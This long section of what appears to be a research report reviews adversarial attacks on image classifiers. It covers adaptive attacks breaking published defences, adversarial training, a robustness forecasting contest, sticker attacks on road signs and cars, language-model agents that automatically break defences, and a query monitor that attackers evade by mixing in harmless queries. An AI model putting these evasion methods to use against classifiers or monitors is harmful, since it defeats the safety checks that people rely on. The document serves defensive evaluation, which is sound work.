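The simplest possible model shows why such small changes can do so much. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers "truck" if the total, its score, is above zero. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. To lower the score as far as the limit allows, the attacker moves every input by the full $\epsilon$, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. If the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the average weight size is 0.01, the score falls by

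$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3{,}072\times 0.01\approx 0.96.$$

A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46 and is no longer classified as a truck, though no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically moves the score by 0.017, about 55 times less than the attack does. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail under attack.

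Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recounts that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had traced the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny changes to the inputs add up much as they do in a weighted sum. The attacker finds the direction of each change from the gradient, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each input. Because the gradient changes as the picture does, the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes it after each one. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient directly, while one with black-box access has to estimate it from the model's answers or search without it.

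### Three re-evaluations

Researchers mostly tested early defences against attacks that already existed. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures, published in seven papers the previous year, against attacks designed to get past them. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attack took the method into account, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. The attacks defeated all ten methods, of which five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple pictures such as digits.

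A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They counted 13 defence papers, nine of which offered protection against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven of those nine relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence leaves the model's weak spots in place and only makes the gradient useless for finding them. Rounding the colour values has this effect, for instance, because a tiny change to a pixel usually vanishes in the rounding and the gradient comes out as zero. Athalye and colleagues worked around the missing gradients, broke six of the seven defences completely and got past the last in 45% of attempts. One defence resizes each picture at random, and its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues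 carried out that attack, accuracy fell to zero.

By 2020 nearly all authors tested their defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017, but this made little difference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Their attacks used only known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers, many of which had reused an adaptive attack built for a different defence. One detector that had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks caught none of the new ones.

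The table gives the accuracy under attack that each defence's inventors reported and the accuracy found on re-evaluation. In every case, the attack could change each pixel by up to about 8/255 of its full range. The images come from CIFAR-10, except for random resizing, which was tested on ImageNet.

| Defence | Reported | Re-evaluated | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding colours in coarse steps, with training on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
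| Cleaning each picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Resizing each picture at random | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with training on attacked pictures | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Combining many models through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Two of these defences, coarse colours and the strongest-signals rule, left the model easier to attack than it would have been with only training on attacked pictures, which gives a robust accuracy of nearly 50%.

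A simple check would have shown that the error-correcting code had not been tested properly. Its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change each colour value by half its range. Changes that large can turn every picture the same plain grey, and with ten classes no model can get more than about 10% of grey pictures right. The inventors' attack must have missed changes that would have caused more errors, yet they presented the results as evidence that the defence was genuine. A buyer can ask a supplier for accuracy figures at increasing limits on the attacker's changes, and should distrust the results if accuracy does not eventually fall to the level of guessing or below.

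### Time from publication to break

How long a defence lasted depends on which dates one compares. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives three months for the ICLR defences, counting from that conference to the one where Athalye and colleagues presented their attacks. But Athalye and colleagues had posted their results in February 2018, so by that measure the defences failed before they were presented at ICLR.

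| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Held | Age of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, May 2017 | 10 | 0 | Up to about a year |
| Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | 9 | 2 | Accepted but not yet presented |
| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 | 0 | Five dated 2020, seven 2019, one 2018 |

Even the oldest of these defences lasted about two years at most. At least one of the 13 failed earlier than the table shows, because other researchers had published a very similar attack on it in 2019. Known tools were enough to break the defences in the 2020 group, so most of the delay was probably the time it took for someone with the right skills to examine them. Other defences may look durable only because nobody has examined them.

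### What has held up

The two ICLR defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. Writing $\theta$ for the model's internal numbers, training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

with the attacker's problem inside the developer's. On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues could not push the standard version below 47% at the usual limit. The other version kept only 15% at half that limit, but its authors had promised just 16%. They had tested it with a strong attack to begin with. Public rankings have since followed the progress of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

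*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the current state of these methods. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it takes a great deal of computation for large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and protects only against the kind of change the model trained on. A drone's detector trained to resist faint pixel changes has no particular protection against a net. Methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as the one by Kumar and colleagues, also withstand attack, but the guarantees typically cover only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

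The same pattern has appeared in neighbouring fields. *AutoDojo* (2026) examines ten defences meant to stop AI agents from obeying instructions hidden in web pages and documents. It finds that fixed tests often greatly overstate the protection, though some defences that restrict the whole system hold. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that developers of defences against the reconstruction of private training data have also relied on fixed attacks, and that simple adaptations of these attacks recover substantially more data from most of the protected models.

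### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since each defence needed its own attack. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could tailor attacks to defences. An agent here is a language model that can read files, run code and revise its work. It receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that stay within the pixel limit. The researchers count a defence as broken if accuracy falls below half its unattacked level.

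The search for defences started with about 612,000 scientific papers and narrowed them to 211 that clearly described different defences and came with code. Most of the code could not be made to run within a few hours. The final set contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course, which are real methods rewritten to be easy to analyse.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real code broken |
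|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the final version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025. Anthropic released all three models within about a year, and the share of real defences broken more than doubled from the first to the third. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so 37% is better treated as a minimum for late 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these beat more than 30 existing ones.

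The large gap between exercises and real code suggests that messy software stopped the agents more often than strong defences did. In the March version of the test, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated programming library, because the agents kept calling functions the library does not have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31% instead of 21%. Agents should therefore break more of the defences even if they only get better at programming.

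Published attacks that broke some of the defences may have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in their test is not conclusive evidence against a defence, since they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences.

Attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The lifetimes in the three re-evaluations will be a poor guide to the future if they mostly reflect how long it took for an expert to take an interest. A supplier, or an opponent who obtained the code, could have agents attack a new defence on the day it is finished.

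### What the record can support

Of the 32 defences in the three re-evaluations, 30 failed at least partly. This 94% failure rate is not a reliable estimate of a new defence's chance of failing, because the researchers did not draw the 32 at random. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea. They reported on every defence they selected, but experts choosing targets may still favour those that look weak. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by taking every paper at one conference that fitted their criteria, but this gave them only nine defences, of which two survived. Even if the nine were typical of all such defences, the true survival rate could be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

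The same few people also produced much of the record. Carlini, who worked on all three re-evaluations and on AutoAdvExBench, writes that he has broken over 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. If he and a handful of others spent a year on other work, fewer defences would be reported broken, and defences would seem to have improved.

Selective publication can make defences look weaker or stronger than they are. Researchers rarely write a paper about an attack that failed, which makes defences look weaker. But Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth a paper, so many successful attacks also go unreported. Reviewers' decisions affect the record too. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, counted 21 papers on attacks and four on defences at two large security conferences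 in 2023. They blame reviewers who reject defences merely because they suspect someone will break them. In 2020 Carlini had made the opposite complaint about machine-learning conferences, which kept accepting broken defences whose authors had argued at length that they had avoided the known flaw.

Attacks in the field also differ from attacks in papers. The researchers changed pixels after the camera had taken the picture, and they had the code of every defence they attacked in 2020. An opponent who can only change the truck has a harder job in that respect, but is helped by having no rule that limits the change to 8/255. Our planner therefore can't use the lifetimes to predict how many months a detector will last. They are still a reason to be very sceptical of a supplier's robust accuracy if only the supplier has tested it. The planner should assume that a defence adds little unless it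 has passed an adaptive test by outsiders, has a mathematical proof, or is plain adversarial training.

### How much access to assume

Most of these results assume white-box access, and researchers disagree about whether that assumption is realistic. Athalye and colleagues argue that a believable threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query it. They see no point in limiting the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust. A defence also has to stop every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

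Attackers can sometimes obtain information about a model that its owner keeps secret. Eykholt and colleagues describe how the face-recognition company Clearview AI left source code and passwords on a badly configured server, from which an attacker could have downloaded information about its models. The email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the messages it scanned. Researchers collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to design messages that evaded the original.

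Eykholt and colleagues conclude instead that such cases were ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies, and that papers that start from full access skip the part of an attack that a defender has the best chance of stopping. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital model that flags staff who open patient records without good reason. In that paper, the attacker is a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the model. If the attacker also saw the complete log of record requests, the illicit request went unflagged 77% of the time, and the extra requests that disguised it always went unflagged. With part of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even to have the partial log, the attacker would need to know about 24,700 requests from one week, while a doctor sees perhaps 140 patients in that time. Anyone in the hospital with that much access could probably bypass the model altogether.

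Attackers outside universities seem to use easier methods than computing adversarial pictures. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and the phishing pages with cropped and blurred images mentioned earlier come from their work. In 2018 two fraudsters got past a Chinese face-recognition system with photographs, a deepfake app and a phone modified to bypass its camera, then issued fake tax invoices. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that someone who has already broken into a computer system can often tamper with its AI component more easily than they could compute an adversarial picture.

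This evidence comes from companies that control their own servers. It covers what attackers have done so far, and defenders mostly learn of the attacks they catch. The worst case is more plausible for our planner than for a hospital because the enemy may capture a drone. A forecast can give separate figures for the periods before and after the enemy has a readable copy of the model and people who can use it.

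### What each level of access is worth

Eykholt and colleagues measured how much an attacker's access to the model matters on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on pixel changes. Their black-box attacker could see the model's confidence scores.

| Model | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 42.7% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial training | 82.6% | 81.3% | 51.6% |

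Under attack, the ordinary model was 40 percentage points more accurate when its parameters were kept secret, but it still lost half its accuracy. The adversarially trained model lost almost no accuracy to the black-box attack. A stronger black-box attack might have lowered accuracy further, because Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only the model's final answers can match white-box attacks if they run long enough.

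Attackers who cannot query the model do worse still. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because two networks of the same design can work quite differently inside. Transfer attacks work much better when the attacker's copy closely resembles the target. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copies of the detection methods on similar data and still got past the originals, so hiding only the trained detector did not protect those methods.

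Access also changes the number of queries. Over 100 attempts on each model, Eykholt and colleagues counted how many an attacker needed for a first success:

| Model | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7 | 63 |
| Adversarial training | 21 | 72 |

Every attempt eventually succeeded, even against the adversarially trained model, which kept half its accuracy in the other experiment. Repeated rounds probably let the changes build up beyond the pixel limit, so the counts are more useful for comparing levels of access than as absolute numbers.

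Successive queries in an attack look much alike, so a monitor can detect an attack by comparing them. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new one nearly matches any of them. With the monitor protecting the adversarially trained model, the white-box attacker succeeded undetected in seven of 100 attempts and the black-box attacker in 13. Mixing in harmless queries raised these numbers to 25 and 23, and attackers almost always succeeded once they sent enough of them to push the earlier attack queries out of the monitor's memory.

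The monitor raised no false alarms on about 132,000 unrelated pictures and voice commands. It would be much less useful on a drone, where successive video frames are nearly identical even when there is no attack. It also can't detect queries to a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer. However, a drone is riskier to probe than a website, because an army could lose many trucks in several dozen attempts, while someone probing a website loses almost nothing.

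If attacks are rare, protection may cost more accuracy than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out the break-even point. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy that protection costs. If every attack fools the ordinary model and the protected one handles attacked inputs as well as others, the two make equally many errors when

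$$A(1-p)=A-z,\quad\text{or}\quad z=pA.$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs by less than 0.95 points. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Eykholt and colleagues' model by 10.5 points, and many attacks still succeeded. Based on their white-box figures, the training is worthwhile only if more than about 18% of inputs are attacked. That threshold falls to about 2% if an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one.

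## Forecasts of attack-resistant accuracy on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best, and it is also the subject of a rare robustness forecast that was later scored. In 2021, a group of forecasters predicted that the best image classifier would be 70.4% accurate under attack the following June. The best model reached 66.6%. Their task was much better defined than our drone planner's, because the test images, the attack and the scoring method were fixed.

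### How the ranking works

Each tiny picture in CIFAR-10 shows an aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Developers train on 50,000 pictures and test on 10,000 others. The attacker must stay within the usual limit of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all the unaltered test pictures right. Under attack, however, the best scores were only a little above 70%.

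All the top models use adversarial training. In the version that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the training program does the following with each picture:

1. It adds a small random change to the picture.
2. It computes which way to move each colour value so as to alter the model's output most, and moves it by 2/255.
3. It repeats this until it has taken ten steps, trimming any total change that exceeds 8/255.
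4. It adjusts the model so that it labels the unaltered picture correctly and gives nearly the same output for the altered one.

An ordinary training step takes about as much computing as running a picture through the model three times. An adversarial step takes nine times as much, or about 27 runs, of which 21 go into making the altered picture.

To compare models fairly, researchers attack them all with the same program, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks, three of which use the model's gradients and one of which needs only its outputs. A picture counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. RobustBench publicly ranks models by this score and excludes defences that merely make the gradients useless.

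Because AutoAttack is a fixed program, a developer could end up with a defence that stops it and little else. RobustBench therefore also invites adaptive attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. In an older copy of the ranking, which Carlini uses in *Initial Query* as an exercise for language models, the two leading models have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. Each model's "best known" accuracy is the same as its AutoAttack accuracy, so nobody had reported an attack that did better. This is a good sign for adversarial training, since most other defences failed once outsiders examined them, although it may partly mean that few people had tried to break these models.

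### The contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 under attack, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Entries closed at the end of September 2021, so forecasters predicted the 2022 scores nine to eleven months ahead.

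Each forecaster entered a probability distribution instead of a single number. Hypermind typically pays by a rule under which people earn most, on average, by stating what they believe. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over the four years, with more money for the later dates. By Steinhardt's count, 60 to 70 people took part, which works out at about $80 per person for each benchmark, or an average of $20 per date. Eli Lifland reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (Lifland, 2022) that he came 70th out of 146 forecasters in the final ranking for 2022. Probably not everyone answered every question.

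These were the combined forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Robustness was the only one of the four where progress fell short of the forecast. The result was within the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance, but near its edge.

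If the four results were independent, well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. They were not quite independent, because better language models raised both the mathematics and the exam scores. Hypermind's entry form also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so a few people may have entered narrower ranges than they wanted. Even so, the ranges were probably too narrow. One result inside its range is weak evidence that the forecasters understood robustness any better than mathematics.

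Low pay may have made people careless, but it can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, for a forecast of the mathematics score in 2026. In June 2022, models had already reached the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Lifland blames his own misses on underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and on giving too little weight to how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. The forecasters may have made the opposite mistake with CIFAR-10 under attack. Researchers had already worked on that benchmark for years, and the easy improvements may have been gone.

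The choice of date also strongly affected how accurate the forecasts appeared. The mathematics record of 50.3% was published on 30 June, the day the contest ended, and the record the day before was about 7%. If the contest had ended one day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high instead of far too low. A record stays flat until someone publishes a better model and then jumps, so a forecaster can be right about the general pace of progress and still score badly on a particular day.

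### The record after June 2022

In 2023 a model reached 70.69% attack-resistant accuracy on CIFAR-10, just above the 70.4% that forecasters had expected for June 2022, so their forecast was about a year early. Another model raised the record to 71.07% that August, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The record rose by about seven points in roughly two years.

When Steinhardt reviewed the second year of the contest, he scored only the mathematics and exam forecasts. The Hypermind forecasters did better on mathematics this time, and the result fell inside their range. They again underestimated progress on the exam questions, where the result was far outside their range. The mathematics and exam results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, close to the middle of each. He had listed the likely sources of improvement, such as larger models and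 more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each might add. Two good results could be luck, but he could use the list to check afterwards which of his reasons had been right. He found that he had left out one source of improvement, which is that larger models usually also train on more data.

### Predicting accuracy from size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues did something like this for robustness, with measurements in place of guesses. They ran adversarial training more than 200 times with models of 6 million to 316 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 5 million to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make the rest. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, for the loss that remains after training:

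$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. $E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $N$ and $D$ become. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, while $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. A further step converts the loss into robust accuracy.

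Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size against the number of pictures. According to the fitted formula, the two should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computing, the best choice is a model about nine times as large and about eleven times as many pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on models trained on images from two generator settings that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted the losses accurately. They also tested it by using it to design new models. The model that scored 70.69% in 2023 had 267 million parameters, which was too many for its computing budget according to the formula. With the same budget, a model with 79 million parameters trained on more images scored 71.59%. Their largest model, which needed more than $10^{21}$ operations, set the record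 of 73.71%.

That model labelled 93.68% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so robustness lowered clean accuracy by about six points. If an ordinary model gets every unaltered picture right and every attacked one wrong, the record model makes fewer errors once attacks exceed about 8% of inputs. The break-even point in the previous section, for the adversarially trained model that Eykholt and colleagues tested, was about 18%.

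### The predicted ceiling

When extended far beyond the training runs, the formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with generated images as good as real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as the record model needed. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips available at the time. Accuracy would rise by about 17 percentage points, an average of less than two points for each tenfold increase in computing.

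A scaling law predicts accuracy from the amount of computing, so forecasting the record for a given date also requires predicting how much computing people will use. If that amount grew tenfold every two years, and each tenfold increase added an average of two points, the record would rise about one point a year. Between 2022 and 2024 it rose more than three times as fast, because developers were also changing their methods. The two leading models of 2023 each used 50 million generated images, while the 2024 record model used 300 million and a better balance between model size and data. The formula describes one family of networks and one way of training them, and a better method could shift the whole curve. The estimate of 3,000 years is therefore a poor forecast of when anyone will reach 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues use it as a reason to look for new methods.

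The ceiling itself depends partly on the kind of curve one fits. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. Two include a term like $E$, below which the loss cannot fall. The third is a simple power law, which has no such limit. For $10^{25}$ operations and one of the better image generators, they give these losses:

| Type of curve | Predicted loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple power law | 0.50 | None |
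| With a limit, first version | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| With a limit, second version | 0.63 | 0.55 |

At $10^{25}$ operations, the simple power law predicts a lower loss than the other two curves reach at any size. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three curves as broadly in agreement, and the curves do agree on how to divide computing between model size and data. But $10^{25}$ operations is thousands of times more than the record model used, and the existing runs are not enough to tell which curve will be right at that scale, so the case for a ceiling on accuracy needs other evidence.

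### Pictures that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for that evidence in the attacked pictures. Under AutoAttack, their record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including the few it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629, first in the attacked version and then in the original, and noted whether their confidence was high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

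The three people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, about a quarter less than on the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the pictures (28%) no longer matched their labels. In some of these, the object was unrecognizable. In 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had turned the picture into a fairly clear image of something else.

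Attacks on a robust model within the 8/255 limit change what the picture shows for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, although the limit is usually chosen to prevent this. An attack on an ordinary model can exploit patterns that people don't notice, but a robust model relies less on these patterns, so the attack has to change features that people use as well.

If people also correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average score on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's ceiling. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human score assumes perfect accuracy on pictures that nobody in the study labelled. The attack was also designed to fool the model, so the score does not measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Only three people, all from one research team, took part. Given the study,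 the ceiling is very likely below 100%, but the 90% figure is much less certain.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid pictures from the test, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This makes sense for a benchmark, because a model shouldn't lose points for missing a horse that is no longer visible. But a drone planner has to count an undetected truck under a net as a miss, even if no person could recognise it in the picture.

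### A rising record and an ageing model

The record rose seven points in the two years after June 2022, but a deployed copy of that month's best model would still score 66.6% against the same attack, and lower against any stronger one. A planner who used the contest's forecasts to predict the drone's accuracy would therefore get even the direction of change wrong. The forecasts could at most help estimate how much better a replacement might be.

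An adversarially trained model may lose very little accuracy over the years to attacks within the pixel limit, since AutoAttack's scores for the leading models had held up against outside attacks. Our drone's opponent has no such limit and can try new materials on the day the drone arrives, whereas the contest used the same attack program on every date.

The size of the forecasters' error is more useful to the planner. They missed by 3.8 points over less than a year, on a public benchmark with thousands of fixed test pictures and a known attack. The drone's forecast has to allow for weather, a small sample of trucks and an opponent looking for new ways to fool the model, so a range of four points either side would be hard to justify. The example forecast's range of 55% to 80% is about three times as wide, but even that may be too narrow if the opponent might start using nets before June.

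## Laboratory attacks on road signs and lidar, repeated on commercial equipment

In the CIFAR-10 contest, the attack program could change any pixel after the picture was taken. An attacker who wants to fool a car has to alter the road sign itself or send false signals to the car's sensors, and the attack has to keep working as the car approaches. Researchers have tried both on commercial equipment. Most published attacks on road signs failed on cars on sale to the public. Attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, worked at much higher speeds and longer distances than earlier laboratory tests had covered.

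### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had white-box access, an assumption Eykholt criticised in the 2024 paper discussed earlier. They built both of the classifiers they attacked. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% clean accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%.

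A pattern computed for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. The researchers therefore collected many photographs of the sign and looked for one pattern $\delta$ that worked on average across all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i+T_i(\delta)),\,y^{*}\big).$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $T_i$ fits the pattern to the sign as it appears in photograph $i$. Further terms keep the pattern small and its colours printable.

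They then photographed the altered sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. For a second test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
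|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

With only 15 photographs, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 78%. The researchers also cropped every image by hand to show little except the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene. With rougher, partly random cropping, the first classifier labelled the stop sign as the attackers' chosen speed limit in 70% of images, and the second did so in 60%. Both classifiers still failed to recognise the stop sign in at least 90% of images.

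The main objection is in the title of a 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and his co-authors soon extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, which the attackers could not inspect.

Researchers still test the sticker method on academic models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four classifiers were each tested at four distances, all under five metres, and classified the sign correctly in six of 16 cases. With a new defence, they were correct in 12. The attackers computed the bars on other models and did not adapt them to the defence, so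 accuracy may be lower against bars that are adapted to it. The test did not involve a car. It mainly confirms that the old attack still works on newer classifiers at close range.

### Thirty attempts on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four of these five models they tested: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

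The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so they relied on transfer attacks, which are computed on one model and used against another. They chose the three published methods for hiding a sign that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world, and used each method to compute one attack on each of two freely available detectors. They tested the resulting six attacks on each of the five functions, running each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine.

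| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, the sticker method adapted to detectors | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful attacks targeted the same car's stop-sign function, and both worked in all three runs. That car still read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although the paper that introduced it reported success on a commercial car.

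Poor reproduction of the attacks probably does not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues had to write their own versions because none of the inventors had released their code. When they repeated the original tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and their version of SIB beat its published rate by 24 points.

Three runs per combination are very few. An attack that hides a sign half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. But the 28 failed combinations failed in all 84 runs, so most of them must have had a low chance of success under these conditions. How far this applies to other cars is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted all the sales of five brands after testing one model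 from each of four.

### One frame and a whole approach

Most laboratory studies count the frames in which an attack works, but a driver needs the car to show the right sign when it matters. These measures can differ in three of the four cars because those cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its position, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and the three cars still had the sign in memory.

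To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work during every part of the approach in which the car could otherwise register the sign. A fake sign needs to work only once. If the approach has $m$ such parts and the attack works in part $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

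With five parts and a 50% chance of success in each, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and gets a fake one accepted 97% of the time. Counting the frames in which the attack succeeds would give 50% for both.

The sticker method shows how much an average can conceal. Wang and colleagues gave it white-box access to an academic detector and measured how often it hid a stop sign at each distance:

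| Distance to the sign | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m | 10–15 m | 5–10 m | 0–5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the sign was hidden | 100% | 99.9% | 65% | 24% | 10% | 42% |

The average is 57%, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is 6.6%. A study that stopped 20 metres away would have reported near-perfect success.

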